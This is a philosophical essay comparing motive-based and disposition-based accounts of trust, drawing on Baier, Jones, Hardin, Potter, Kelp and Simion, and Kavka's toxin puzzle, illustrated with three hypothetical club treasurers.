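# Intentions or dispositions as the ground of trust, and how far conduct reveals either

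## Trust, intentions and dispositions: what is being contrasted

Trust is a way of depending on other people. When patients trust doctors with their health, or travellers trust strangers for directions, they give them the power to do harm and expect them not to use it. Philosophers wrote little about trust as a subject of its own until the 1980s, but since then they have argued a good deal about what it should rest on. Some say it should rest on the other person's intentions and motives, meaning what they plan to do and why. Others say it should rest on the person's dispositions, meaning how they reliably behave as circumstances change, and others again on what a promise or a role binds the person to do. The whole debate faces a practical difficulty because people can observe each other's conduct, but very different characters can produce the same conduct.

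### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers who write on trust distinguish it from mere reliance. Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, describes relying on something as planning on its happening and working around the supposition that it will. This doesn't require much confidence. Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", as when people may keep buying food at the local shop after a poisoning scare because they have no other.

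Trust differs from mere reliance in what a failure can amount to. Baier's test is whether the failure could be a betrayal, or at least a letdown, or could only disappoint. In the encyclopedia's example, an alarm clock that fails to ring makes its owner late. The owner may well be annoyed, but it would be odd to feel wronged by a clock. A friend who agreed to phone at six and then couldn't be bothered has let the sleeper down. Baier's own example is more telling because it shows that one can rely on a person in just the way one relies on a machine. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have had reason to be disappointed but not to complain.

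The test identifies trust without explaining it. Baier explains trust as counting on another person's goodwill, and her critics have offered several alternatives. Some cases also don't fit the test neatly. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse the privilege, hoping the loan will make him more responsible. If he does abuse it, "betrayal" seems too strong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a possible exception. A trusted friend can also fail by accident, as when her phone dies overnight. For the test, the relationship only has to leave room for betrayal, even if a given failure isn't one.

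Ordinary speech is looser than this, since people say they trust their car to start or the ice to hold. Paul Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of the word, meaning reliance plus a belief that things will turn out well. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a more radical doubt about whether trust is a kind of reliance at all. Someone can decide to rely on a rickety ladder for the practical reason that there is no other way onto the roof, but it is hard to see how anyone could decide to trust for that kind of reason. The objection is fair, though it does not undermine Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment.

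Trusting someone also means not taking some precautions. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, gives examples such as leaving a closed diary where one's partner will see it, or not asking for a second quote when the mechanic says the car needs lots of work. It is unclear how much checking is compatible with trust. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone who claims to trust a driver to go straight home but secretly follows the whole way has stopped trusting. A parent who buys extra insurance before handing over the car keys can do so without ceasing to trust.

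People usually trust someone to do particular things. They might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. Philosophers therefore tend to treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A relies partly on B's competence, since a devoted neighbour could still kill the plants by overwatering them.

In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C, rather than trusting B to do X. If X is a definite act, such as posting a letter, B seems to need only a dependable habit of doing it. But if C is something to look after, B has to judge how to look after it and where the job ends. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he misjudges where his job ends.

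Faulkner has argued that the three-place form is not basic, citing infants, who seem to trust their mothers without having any particular task in mind. Harold Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, replied that Faulkner's case depends on treating three-place trust as a mixture of attitude and action, which Noonan thinks is a mistake. Whichever of them is right, the three-place form is the useful one for deciding whom to put in charge of what.

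### Intention, motive and disposition

An intention, in the sense that matters most for trust, is a plan or settled aim to do a particular thing. It is more than a strong desire, since a person can badly want to quit a job for years without intending to. Michael Bratman (1987), whose planning theory is the standard reference, described intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes, ones which we are disposed to retain without reconsideration". A pro-attitude is any state of favouring something. Having an intention also leads a person to reason about how to carry it out.

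Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), illustrates how intention works with a trip home. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to reach the airport. His plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, which leaves him to weigh a cab against a bus. When the time comes, the intention will normally control what he does. Until then he will normally not reconsider it, because people who kept reopening their plans could not coordinate their own actions or coordinate with others. Some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, deny that intention is a state of mind and think of it as already being under way with an action. On either view, someone who intends to do something is committed to it in a way that someone who merely wants to do it is not.

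A motive is the consideration or desire that moves someone to act. In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*, a man who is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house finds out that the water is poisonous and goes on pumping. He intends to pump, and his motive is his wages. He has no wish to kill the household, but on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading he poisons them intentionally, since he knows what he is doing. His lack of ill will does little to reassure. Anscombe also imagines him protesting that he was only doing his job, and asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so.

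Motives can differ even when the stated reason is the same. Maria Alvarez's *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (2015) describes someone who gives a patient a lethal overdose because the patient has a painful chronic condition. The motive was compassion if the aim was to end the suffering, but greed if the aim was to keep the cost of care from using up an inheritance.

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest definition, which is a conditional: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to come about. A glass, for example, is disposed to shatter when struck. The definition has well-known problems. For example, packing can stop a fragile glass from breaking without making it any less fragile. Even so, a disposition can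 exist without ever showing itself, so a glass that nobody ever drops may be as fragile as one that has shattered. Everyday words for dispositions also leave C and M vague. "Fragile" doesn't specify whether twisting counts or only striking. "Honest" and "reliable" are vague in the same way, so calling someone reliable conveys very little unless one adds what they can be relied on to do and in what circumstances.

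Intentions and dispositions overlap, which is one reason it is hard to distinguish trusting someone's intentions from trusting their dispositions. Intentions involve dispositions. For Bratman, resistance to reconsideration is a defining feature of an intention, so a person who dropped every plan at the first distraction would hardly count as having plans.

Motives, too, are closely related to dispositions. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind*, even identified the two. On his view, to say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that his boasting fits his general pattern of doing whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he gets the chance. Alvarez repeats Anscombe's objection that people can act from vanity once or twice without being vain, which seems decisive against the identification. But Alvarez also argues that the disposition depends on the motive, since a person is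 generous only if they have acted from generosity often enough. Many of the dispositions that people prize in one another are likewise tendencies to act from certain motives, and nobody could describe them fully without mentioning those motives.

Still, intentions and dispositions can vary independently. Two people can share a tendency to pay their debts, one from pride and the other from fear of the bailiffs. A loving but forgetful friend may also follow through less often than someone with the same motive and a better memory.

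### Three treasurers

Three similar clubs each have a treasurer, and an outside auditor checks all three sets of books. Each treasurer has balanced the books to the penny for 36 months running. Anna does it because she cares about the members and would hate to see them lose money. Ben does it because he reliably does what a role requires; if he were club secretary, he would be just as careful with the minutes. Carl does it because the auditor would catch him if he didn't.

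If the audits stop, Anna still has her reason for keeping good books. So does Ben, unless he has based his idea of the role on the auditor's checklist, in which case he may neglect some of the work. Carl has lost his only reason. He might carry on for a while out of habit, or because he worries that a member will ask to see the accounts, but the description of him gives the members no grounds to expect it.

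Now suppose that the audits continue but the members turn disagreeable, grumbling about the fees and accusing the treasurer of incompetence. Anna becomes the one to worry about, because she has behaved well out of affection, and affection can wear out. How much to worry depends on whether she cares about these particular people or about anyone whose money she holds. Ben still behaves well, and so does Carl, who doesn't care how the members treat him. If a club has regular audits and disagreeable members, Carl may be a safer choice than Anna.

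Or suppose the treasurer could take a large sum without anyone noticing, including the auditor. Carl has no reason not to take it. Anna probably leaves the money alone, since the members would lose by it, but her care for them could also lead to irregularities. If one member were about to lose her house, Anna might quietly lend her the club's savings, which repeats the problem of the purple nursery. Ben is harder to predict, because thirty-six months of bookkeeping have shown how he handles routine, but he has never had unobserved access to serious money. His disposition may or may not extend to that situation, and calling him reliable doesn't settle whether it does.

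Faulkner takes from Bernard Williams a list of motives people have for cooperating: fear of sanctions, self-interest, valuing cooperation and valuing friendly relations. Carl acts only on the first, and Anna's motive is close to the last, but most actual treasurers, like most people, act on several at once. Baier makes the same point about a shopkeeper. His customers may rely on his interest in profit to keep the food safe and also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this costs him no profit.

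### Three questions

A club member deciding whether to trust a treasurer can be asking any of three questions. The first is which fact about the treasurer would make trust fitting, so that trust is the right attitude and a theft would be a betrayal. The second is which fact predicts what the treasurer will do. The third is which facts a club member could find out.

The answers can differ widely. While the audits last, the auditor's calendar is the best predictor of Carl's conduct, and a very good one, but it would be a strange reason to say he deserves trust. In *Trust*, Baier (1991) says that if we learn people do what we trust them to do only because exposure would harm them badly, that is reason enough to stop trusting them. We may still rely on them after we stop.

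Whether a person is trustworthy is also a separate question from whether others can establish it. A clock becomes reliable as soon as someone repairs its gears, before it has run for a day, and *Can Trust itself ground a Reason?* argues that a speaker can likewise be trustworthy without any history of telling the truth. But nobody can inspect a speaker as a repairer inspects a clock. Anna may have been as trustworthy in her first month as in her thirty-sixth, when the members had far more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction. It calls trust well-grounded when the person is trustworthy, and justified when the trust is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it. A member who has seen 36 clean statements from Carl, and has no hint of his motives, might be justified in trusting him and still be mistaken about him.

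People who appear to disagree about trust are often answering different questions on this list. At a meeting of Carl's club, one member says that Carl is fine, since the books have balanced for three years and the auditor is due back in March. Another wouldn't trust him, because he would rob them if he could. A third says that nobody can know Carl's motives, so they had better rely on the accounts. All three could be right, because the first is predicting what Carl will do, the second is judging whether he merits trust, and the third is talking about what anyone can know.

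On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust people is just to judge the risk of relying on them low and to rely on them accordingly. Their motive doesn't matter so long as it lasts. If that is correct, the question about fittingness adds nothing to the question of prediction, and Carl is trustworthy for as long as the audits continue. Philosophers who want to preserve the difference between betrayal and disappointment have to reject this view, but they disagree about what else trust requires.

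The questions are also related. If Anna really cares about the members, that is a reason to expect her to keep good books after the audits stop, a situation her record doesn't cover. So even a member who only wants to predict what she will do has some reason to ask about her motives.

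## The view that trust rests on the other's motives

Most of the club members would think less of Carl if they learned why he keeps honest books. Philosophers who rest trust on motives think the members would be right. On this view, a trustworthy treasurer must be competent and do what the members are counting on, and must do it for the right sort of reason. These philosophers agree less about which reasons qualify. Annette Baier's answer was goodwill. Karen Jones, in her early work, added that the trustee must respond to the trustor's dependence, and Russell Hardin thought that even self-interest of the right kind could qualify.

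### Goodwill and betrayal

Baier starts from the fact that people cannot look after everything they care about alone. Bringing up a child or recovering from an illness takes other people's help, and anyone in a position to help can also do harm. A trustor therefore needs some reason to expect that the other person won't. The reason might be that the other person has dependable habits, fears getting caught, or has plans that the harm would spoil.

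But people often depend on one another's psychology in these ways without trust. A blackmailer depends on his victim's fear, and a comedian on his audience's reactions. If the victim goes to the police or nobody laughs, the blackmailer or the comedian may be furious, but neither can complain of betrayal. Baier's explanation is that neither was relying on anyone's goodwill. When people do rely on someone's goodwill, a failure can show that the person didn't care about them, or didn't care enough, which gives them reason to feel betrayed. She defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and she includes vulnerability to a lack of goodwill.

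The argument depends on its explanation of why some failures are betrayals and others only disappointments. Baier's opponents can accept this distinction but explain it differently. Katherine Hawley, for instance, thinks a broken commitment makes the difference.

Baier doesn't require the trustee's motives to be pure. She imagines an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife and begins to suspect that she would like to bring them up to reject his values. He can reasonably go on trusting her if he is confident that her other motives will outweigh that wish. If he decides that only fear of him stops her, Baier says he would be sensible to take away nearly all her discretion, because she could use it to work against him. So the trustee's motive also affects how much freedom the trustor can safely give.

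Baier thinks poorly of the husband's moral position, and the example leads her to a test for whether a trust relationship is decent. The relationship is bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about that reliance. A wife who learns that her husband is counting on her fear has a reason to look for ways around it. If she learns that he is counting on her love for the children, she will probably love them no less. The test also applies to the treasurers. The members could safely tell Anna that they rely on her caring about them, but telling Carl that they rely on his fear of the auditor might prompt him to think about the auditor's weaknesses. Baier accepts some reliance on fear, for example when citizens trust one another not to commit open crimes.

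### Why people mind about motives

This view assumes that people care about one another's motives as well as about what those motives lead to. P. F. Strawson gave the classic description of that concern in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He was asking whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true, but he began with ordinary dealings between people. If a man accidentally treads on a friend's hand while trying to help him, it may hurt just as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the friend won't resent it in the same way. Similarly, people feel grateful to someone who meant to do them good, but not to someone whose plans benefited them only as a side effect.

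Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, meaning reactions to "the good or ill will or indifference of others towards us". He thought they reflect a demand for some goodwill or regard from the people we deal with, though we expect much more from a lover than from a stranger. This explains why "He was pushed" can excuse someone who injured another person's hand. The injury is just as bad, but he may still have had all the regard for the other person that could be asked of him.

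Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", invite people to drop the demand itself, at least for a while. They then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing someone as a case to manage, treat or train, and perhaps to take precautions against. They can negotiate with him, but they can only pretend to quarrel with him. The members could easily come to treat Carl this way, putting their effort into keeping the audits regular and paying little attention to his attitude towards them.

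If betrayal, like resentment, is a reaction to what another person's conduct shows about their will, then the betrayed person was presumably relying on that will. Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made the related point that only things with wills can have goodwill, so people can rely on machines but can trust only agents. She counted firms and government bodies as agents.

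However, the conclusion doesn't quite follow from Strawson's observations. They concern how people react after an injury, and people can resent ill will from someone they never relied on. If a passing cyclist spits at a pedestrian, the pedestrian will resent it without having trusted the cyclist. Strawson makes it plausible that trust involves the trustee's will, but he leaves open whether the trustor has to count on goodwill in particular.

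### Being moved by another's dependence

Goodwill alone might not be enough for trust, since Anna might lend some of the club's savings to a member in trouble. Jones's *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996) adds a condition that bears on such cases. On her definition, which Zac Cogley quotes in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012), the trustor is optimistic that the other person's goodwill and competence will extend to their dealings in some domain, and also expects the other person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her".

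So Anna has to treat the thought that the members are counting on her as a reason to leave their savings alone. Wishing people well in general isn't enough. This reason doesn't have to outweigh all others. A man on his way to collect a friend from the airport may stop at a road accident, and the friend can still trust him. But Jones says people wouldn't trust someone if they thought other considerations would reliably override their dependence. If Anna always found a more deserving use for the money, the members would have no reason to trust her with it, however kind she was.

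Jones also thought of trust as an emotional outlook, closer to hope than to prediction. One reason was that trust affects how people interpret what they see. Othello, for example, trusts Iago and misses signs of treachery that would be obvious to anyone else. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, she held that the optimism involved in trust restricts what people will infer about how others are likely to act. This is awkward for views that base trust on motives, because a trustor needs to notice when the other person's motives change, and trust may make that harder.

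Cogley accepts that trust has this effect but denies that only an emotion can produce it. Beliefs can bias people too, as when people who find someone likeable credit them with other good qualities. He also argues that hope isn't enough for trust. His example is Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband John, an American politician, had an affair. Suppose she decides not to check up on him when he travels. She might do this because she believes he will be faithful, or because, despite real doubts, she decides that checking would wear her out and upset the children. She trusts him only in the first case, though she may hope for the best in both. This seems right about a betrayed wife, but it fits less well with the parents who lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it.

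### Situations nobody planned for

The most practical argument for caring about motives concerns new situations that no rule covers. A critic suggested to Baier that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion, since all he has to do is put it in the box. She replied that in Washington the authorities seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day as a security precaution. A parent trusts the child who finds a sealed box to do something sensible, which probably means bringing the letter home rather than leaving it on the ledge or wandering the city looking for another box. Nobody told him what to do about a sealed mailbox, and none of his earlier successful trips involved one.

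Contracts have the same limitation. A contract is useful because it specifies exactly what each party must do, so it can cover only what somebody thought of. When Baier lets a plumber into her basement, she trusts him to do whatever is necessary and safe. She couldn't list the acceptable methods in advance unless she were a competent plumber herself, and it wouldn't occur to her to make him promise not to blow up the house. Nor does she think that honoring agreements is enough to make someone trustworthy. Shylock, in *The Merchant of Venice*, breaks no agreement and insists on the letter of one, but Baier doesn't consider him trustworthy. She would also feel let down by a friend who left his suddenly ill mother alone to help her move house because he had promised to, and she would accept no more promises from him.

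She gives a happier example of postmen in some Greek villages and small Austrian towns, who read her postcards and told her the news as they handed them over. This was not part of their job, but because they took an interest, they knew when she had moved and brought her post to the new address without instructions.

A record shows what someone has done in past situations, and it is consistent with many ways of acting in a new one. Someone who cares about the letter, or about the person who wrote it, can work out what would be best for the letter in the new situation. A trustor who knows about that concern can expect a sensible action even if they can't predict what it will be.

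One difficulty with this argument is that trustors most need goodwill when the trusted person has discretion, but discretion also makes motives harder to check and goodwill easier to fake. A plumber who does a bad job on purpose can present it as an honest mistake, and Baier says that trust brings a special vulnerability to "disguised ill will".

The argument also doesn't single out affection. A conscientious postman who cared about getting letters to people, but had no feelings about Baier, might have found out her new address too. The argument supports a motive directed at the purpose of the task, and goodwill towards the trustor is only one such motive. Even someone with a suitable motive may find it unclear how to use their discretion. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, considers five standards that trustworthy people might follow and rejects four.

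### Self-interest

Hardin (2002) gave the motive view a less demanding form, which he called encapsulated interest. The trustee wants to keep up a relationship with the trustor, and so has a reason to treat the trustor's interests as part of their own. A greengrocer might pick out good tomatoes for a regular customer because she wants him to come back next week. As *From Trust to Trustworthiness* summarises Hardin, a person is trustworthy towards someone in a given matter when acting in the other's interest is in their own interest. To trust them is to believe this.

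This view is attractive because trustors often know little about other people's motives except where their self-interest lies. It is also more discriminating than the view that trust is just a low estimate of risk. Carl's good conduct depends on the auditor, and he has no particular wish to stay on good terms with the members, so he isn't trustworthy by Hardin's standard even while the audits last. He would be trustworthy if he valued the post and knew he would keep it only as long as the members benefited from him.

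Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, objects to Hardin's account with the example of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. They have an interest in not being treated as sexual objects, but he can ignore it without losing them because they don't know about the daydreams. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, because he has taken on enough of their interests to keep the relationship going. McLeod says the women would deny that he is trustworthy if they knew why he employed them, and in her view Hardin has described only reliability.

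Because Hardin ties trustworthiness to particular matters, he could reply that the women might be right to trust their employer to pay them on time and wrong to trust him to respect them. That weakens the example somewhat, but I doubt it would satisfy the women, who would probably feel betrayed about the whole job and not just about the one thing the arrangement didn't cover.

The example also suggests a more general weakness. A trustee who acts on encapsulated interest has a reason to serve the trustor only as far as the relationship requires, and the relationship doesn't require that service when the trustor will never find out.

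### Whether goodwill is enough, or even necessary

Richard Holton (1994) pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Cogley develops the case using Bernie Madoff, who for years paid earlier investors with money from new ones. Suppose Madoff tells a prospective investor that a wonderful deal will fall through without her. He expects her to be kind and competent, and to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her. These expectations meet all of Jones's conditions. But if she turned him down, it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed, and he would presumably just look for someone else.

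Holton suggested that to trust people is to rely on them from the "participant stance", the attitude of involvement that Strawson contrasted with the objective attitude. Pamela Hieronymi developed this into the idea that a trustor focuses on the other person's reasons for acting. Cogley replies that one can do this without trusting. He imagines that a city hires him to ask drivers why they stop at a four-way junction. On the way home he meets a driver who told him earlier that she stops because she is worried about accidents. He relies on her to stop, and he knows her reason for stopping. If she pulls out in front of him, he may well be angry, but he won't feel betrayed.

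Cogley thinks the missing element is entitlement. A trustor believes that the other person will show goodwill and owes it to them because of a relationship such as friendship. Madoff knows that his victim owes him no such goodwill. Cogley takes the feeling of betrayal to be distress at the breach of an important relationship. A customer whose dry cleaner tears her new shirt will normally be angry and disappointed, but she might feel betrayed if they had confided in each other for years and she had come to think of him as something like a friend.

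This deals with the trickster, but it changes the motive view considerably. Goodwill was supposed to explain why some failures are betrayals. If a betrayal is a failure to give people what a relationship entitles them to, then the entitlement explains much of why it is a betrayal, and it is less clear why what is owed has to be goodwill. Someone who owes a friend honesty or punctuality could betray the friend by being dishonest or late.

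Unwelcome trust raises a different problem. A mere acquaintance may start to expect someone to behave like a close friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who object to this mind being counted on, not the other person's optimism about their goodwill. Jones's condition helps here because it makes counting on someone a separate part of trust. A related problem is that people can be reliably kind and still have the wrong values for what they are trusted to do. Patients who want to know the truth won't trust a doctor who hides bad diagnoses to spare people's feelings, even if they are sure he means well.

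Onora O'Neill (2002), among others, denies that trust requires goodwill. People trust strangers without knowing how those strangers feel about them, and a patient might trust a surgeon who obviously finds him tiresome. Baier can reply that the goodwill may be minimal. She trusts strangers in the library stacks to leave her alone, but she wouldn't regard it as a breach of trust if one of them shoved her out of the way of falling books. She concludes that she is trusting them to look after her safety, in a weak sense of "look after".

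McLeod suggests that in such cases the relevant motive is moral integrity. A stranger committed to common decency will give honest directions to anyone who asks, even someone she dislikes. On this view motives still matter, but the motive need not be concern for the trustor. Critics object that this makes trust too moral, and the objection has some merit, since conspirators also have to trust one another.

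If goodwill means friendly feeling, many people whom others trust don't have it. The word can be broadened to include conscientiousness and decency, but if it covers any creditable motive, the claim that trust rests on goodwill has very little content. In 1996 Jones used the word broadly enough to include conscientiousness, but she later came to think that this made it "a meaningless catchall that merely reports the presence of some positive motive". She therefore gave up her goodwill theory and now explains trustworthiness by how people respond to others' dependence on them.

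Calling the broad notion of goodwill "meaningless" may be too strong, since it still rules out Carl's fear of the auditor and the sexist employer's reason for treating his staff well. But it amounts to a list of acceptable motives, which doesn't explain what they have in common or why acting against them should count as betrayal. This is a serious loss, because Baier's case for goodwill was that it explained betrayal.

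### Experiments on repairing trust

Sanford Goldberg (2026) notes that trust can go wrong through incompetence or bad motivation, and that bad motivation tends to provoke much stronger reactions, such as resentment and a sense of betrayal. Psychologists have studied a similar contrast by looking at what it takes to repair trust.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a recorded job interview. The candidate was accused of having understated a client's capital gains on a tax return in a previous job. Some participants heard that the candidate hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that the candidate had done it deliberately to please an important client. The candidate then either apologised or denied responsibility, which made four versions.

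An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but less when it was of dishonesty. The researchers argue that an apology admits guilt but also signals that the person will do better. People know that competent accountants sometimes make mistakes, so they give weight to the promise of improvement. But they take a single deliberate fraud as strong evidence of dishonesty, so admitting to one loses more trust than expressing regret restores. A second study added later evidence about whether the candidate was guilty. Denial did worse than apology if the evidence showed guilt, and better if it showed innocence.

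Two follow-ups fit the same pattern. Kim and colleagues found in 2006 that people did better to apologise and accept all the blame after a failure of competence, but to apologise and blame circumstances in part after a failure of integrity. Ferrin and colleagues found in 2007 that declining to comment did about as badly as an apology when the accusation concerned integrity, and about as badly as a denial when it concerned competence.

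The tax return was equally wrong in both versions of the first study, so participants were responding to the reason for the error, but this doesn't show that they cared about the reason for its own sake. An accountant who cheats to please one client may well cheat to please another, so even an employer who wanted only to predict the next tax return would consider the reason. The studies also compared ways of repairing trust, so they don't directly measure how much more a bad motive damages trust than a lack of skill does.

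They offer even less support for goodwill. The dishonest accountant wanted to please a client and may have felt goodwill towards him. Participants, imagining themselves as the accountant's next employer, still counted the fraud against him. They seem to have wanted someone with principles, which is closer to McLeod's idea of integrity than to Baier's goodwill.

In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues had participants play a repeated game. In each round, participants could pass money to a partner, which increased its value, and the partner could then return a share or keep it all. Trust recovered when a partner who had behaved badly began to return money consistently. It never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them, even when the partner apologised, promised to change and returned money just as consistently.

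Here the partners' records of returning money were the same, and the lie made a lasting difference. But a participant might reasonably expect a liar to cheat again when it pays, so the result is also what we would expect if participants cared only about predicting what the partner would do. To tell whether they also cared about his motives, an experimenter would have to remove the risk of a repeat, perhaps by telling participants that the partner could no longer keep the money, and see whether they still held the lie against him.

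## The view that trust rests on stable dispositions

Anyone who has to predict what a partner will do next wants to know how the partner tends to behave, and the partner's feelings may matter only as far as they improve the prediction. Some philosophers define trustworthiness itself by such tendencies, but they disagree about which tendency it requires. On one view, it is a virtue, and so part of a good character. On a less demanding view, a person only has to meet their obligations reliably, more or less whatever the reason.

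### Trustworthiness as a virtue

Potter (2002), in *How Can I Be Trusted?*, focused on the trustee's responsibility rather than the trustor's risk, which other writers had emphasised. She distinguished specific trustworthiness, which exists within a particular relationship, from full trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy towards everyone. She thought trustworthiness required more than goodwill. In one of her cases, a convicted felon and his mother may wish each other well, and she may be able to count on him completely, yet most people wouldn't describe him as trustworthy.

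Her model is Aristotle's account of virtue. A fully trustworthy person looks after what others entrust to them "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is", with neither too much care nor too little. The babysitter in Baier's example, who started painting the nursery purple, erred towards excess.

Potter describes trustworthiness as a disposition to respond to trust appropriately, given the relationship and the other virtues that the person has or ought to have, such as justice and compassion. It can't be a tendency to do whatever people trust one to do because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they might trust one to hide a murder. Sometimes the appropriate response is to tell the trustor to look elsewhere. The thesis *Trustworthiness as a virtue* accepts that this leaves a great deal to the trustee's discretion, which it likens to practical wisdom, the good judgement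 that Aristotle thought the virtues needed. If the comparison holds, the child who brought the letter home from the sealed mailbox may have needed good judgement as much as affection.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Potter's definition is close to circular, because it explains trustworthy people as people whom others can count on. The definition also includes some people it should exclude. If the sexist employer behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions, his staff can still count on him because of the sort of person he is, one who worries about sanctions. Potter could answer that he lacks justice, which seems true, but then his lack of justice excludes him, and it is less clear what trustworthiness adds to justice.

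### Trustworthiness as meeting one's obligations

Kelp and Simion (2023), in *What is trustworthiness?*, treat trustworthiness as a disposition without requiring virtue. They begin with the ideal case and say that a person is maximally trustworthy to do X if and only if they have a maximally strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to do X. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, explain the strength of this disposition as the probability that the person does X, given that they have an obligation to do X and that conditions are suitable.

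Nobody is maximally trustworthy, so the account treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree, measured by closeness to that ideal. George usually washes the dishes when it is his turn, but not during the Eurovision final or when he has nearly finished a book. Ann also skips the dishes for Eurovision but never for a book, so she is closer to the ideal and therefore more trustworthy about the dishes.

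How trustworthy Ann must be for people to call her simply "trustworthy", rather than "more" or "less" trustworthy, depends on the context. If she and George are teenagers helping at home, people will set a fairly low threshold. They will expect more if the two are professional dishwashers in a restaurant.

The obligations need not be moral. A professional thief can be trustworthy about delivering the goods a client has ordered. This account therefore has room for trust among conspirators, which had no obvious place in the appeal to moral integrity. But there has to be some obligation. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits, but he had no obligation to help them do so. On this account, his habits made him reliable but showed nothing interesting about his trustworthiness.

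People also call someone trustworthy without saying what for. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, which extends the account to AI systems, handle such remarks with a threshold that has two dimensions, breadth and depth. Breadth concerns which obligations count. If the claim is that Ann is a trustworthy physician, her role supplies a list that includes diagnosing illnesses and prescribing drugs. The speaker's interests then narrow that list, so her patients and the hospital's managers may have different lists in mind. If the claim is only that Ann is trustworthy, the speaker's interests alone determine the list. Depth concerns how strong her disposition has to be for each obligation on the list. The account allows several acceptable lists, because people can be trustworthy in different ways, but Ann's dispositions must be strong enough for every obligation on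 at least one of them.

This last condition affects whether a treasurer counts as trustworthy. Suppose the members care about accurate books and about the treasurer leaving the reserve fund alone, and they want a strength of at least 95 per cent on each. Anna might reach 99 per cent on the books but only 90 per cent on the reserve, because of her soft spot for members in trouble. Her excellent bookkeeping doesn't make up for the shortfall, so by this standard she isn't a trustworthy treasurer, though she would be if the club had no reserve.

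Ben does well on breadth. On this account, the doubt about how he would handle unobserved access to a large sum is a doubt about depth, so we at least know which number is missing.

Carl is harder to place because his case depends on which conditions count as suitable. If they include the audits, his disposition to keep honest books is about as strong as anyone's. But an example from Simion and Willard-Kyle suggests that they would exclude the audits. George looks after a friend's dog, but only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does. Simion and Willard-Kyle say that he isn't trustworthy about the dog and that the friend's trust hasn't fully succeeded. Carl's auditor seems to play much the same role as George's parents. However, the definition alone doesn't explain why suitable conditions exclude this kind of outside help but not, say, a working calculator.

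### Why an intention may not be enough

One argument for preferring dispositions is that people can usually revise their intentions when the time comes to act on them. A candidate for treasurer may sincerely plan in January to spend a dull weekend in December on the annual accounts. By December he will have collected his fee, and he may wonder why he should do the work.

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents a stark version of the problem. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay them a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention. If they have it, the money will reach their bank account tomorrow morning, and they can keep it without drinking the toxin. The rules exclude side bets, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

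A day's illness in exchange for a million dollars looks like a bargain, and the person needn't even fall ill, because the money is paid for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not they drink it. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will have arrived or it won't have, and drinking can't change that. They know tonight that they will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If they also know that they will decide tomorrow on the reasons they have tomorrow, they must expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how anyone can intend to do what they fully expect to decide against. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because they would benefit from having it.

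Kavka was writing about intentions, which he considered a kind of disposition based on reasons to act. But his puzzle also helps the case for standing dispositions. Someone with a settled tendency to carry out their decisions without reconsidering them can predict that they will drink the toxin, so they can sincerely intend to, and they collect the million. Much trust is similar, in that the trustor hands something over before the trustee has to act. If the fee was the candidate's only reason for planning to do the accounts, he faces the problem the billionaire posed. A club that understood this would have no reason to believe his January assurances, and would do better with someone who finishes jobs out of habit.

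The argument is weaker when the trustee has other reasons to act. Drinking the toxin does nobody any good, but the accounts matter to the members, and Anna will still care about the members in December. She can therefore intend to do the work without any special tendency to stick to plans. The puzzle applies to intentions that people form only to gain something from having the intention.

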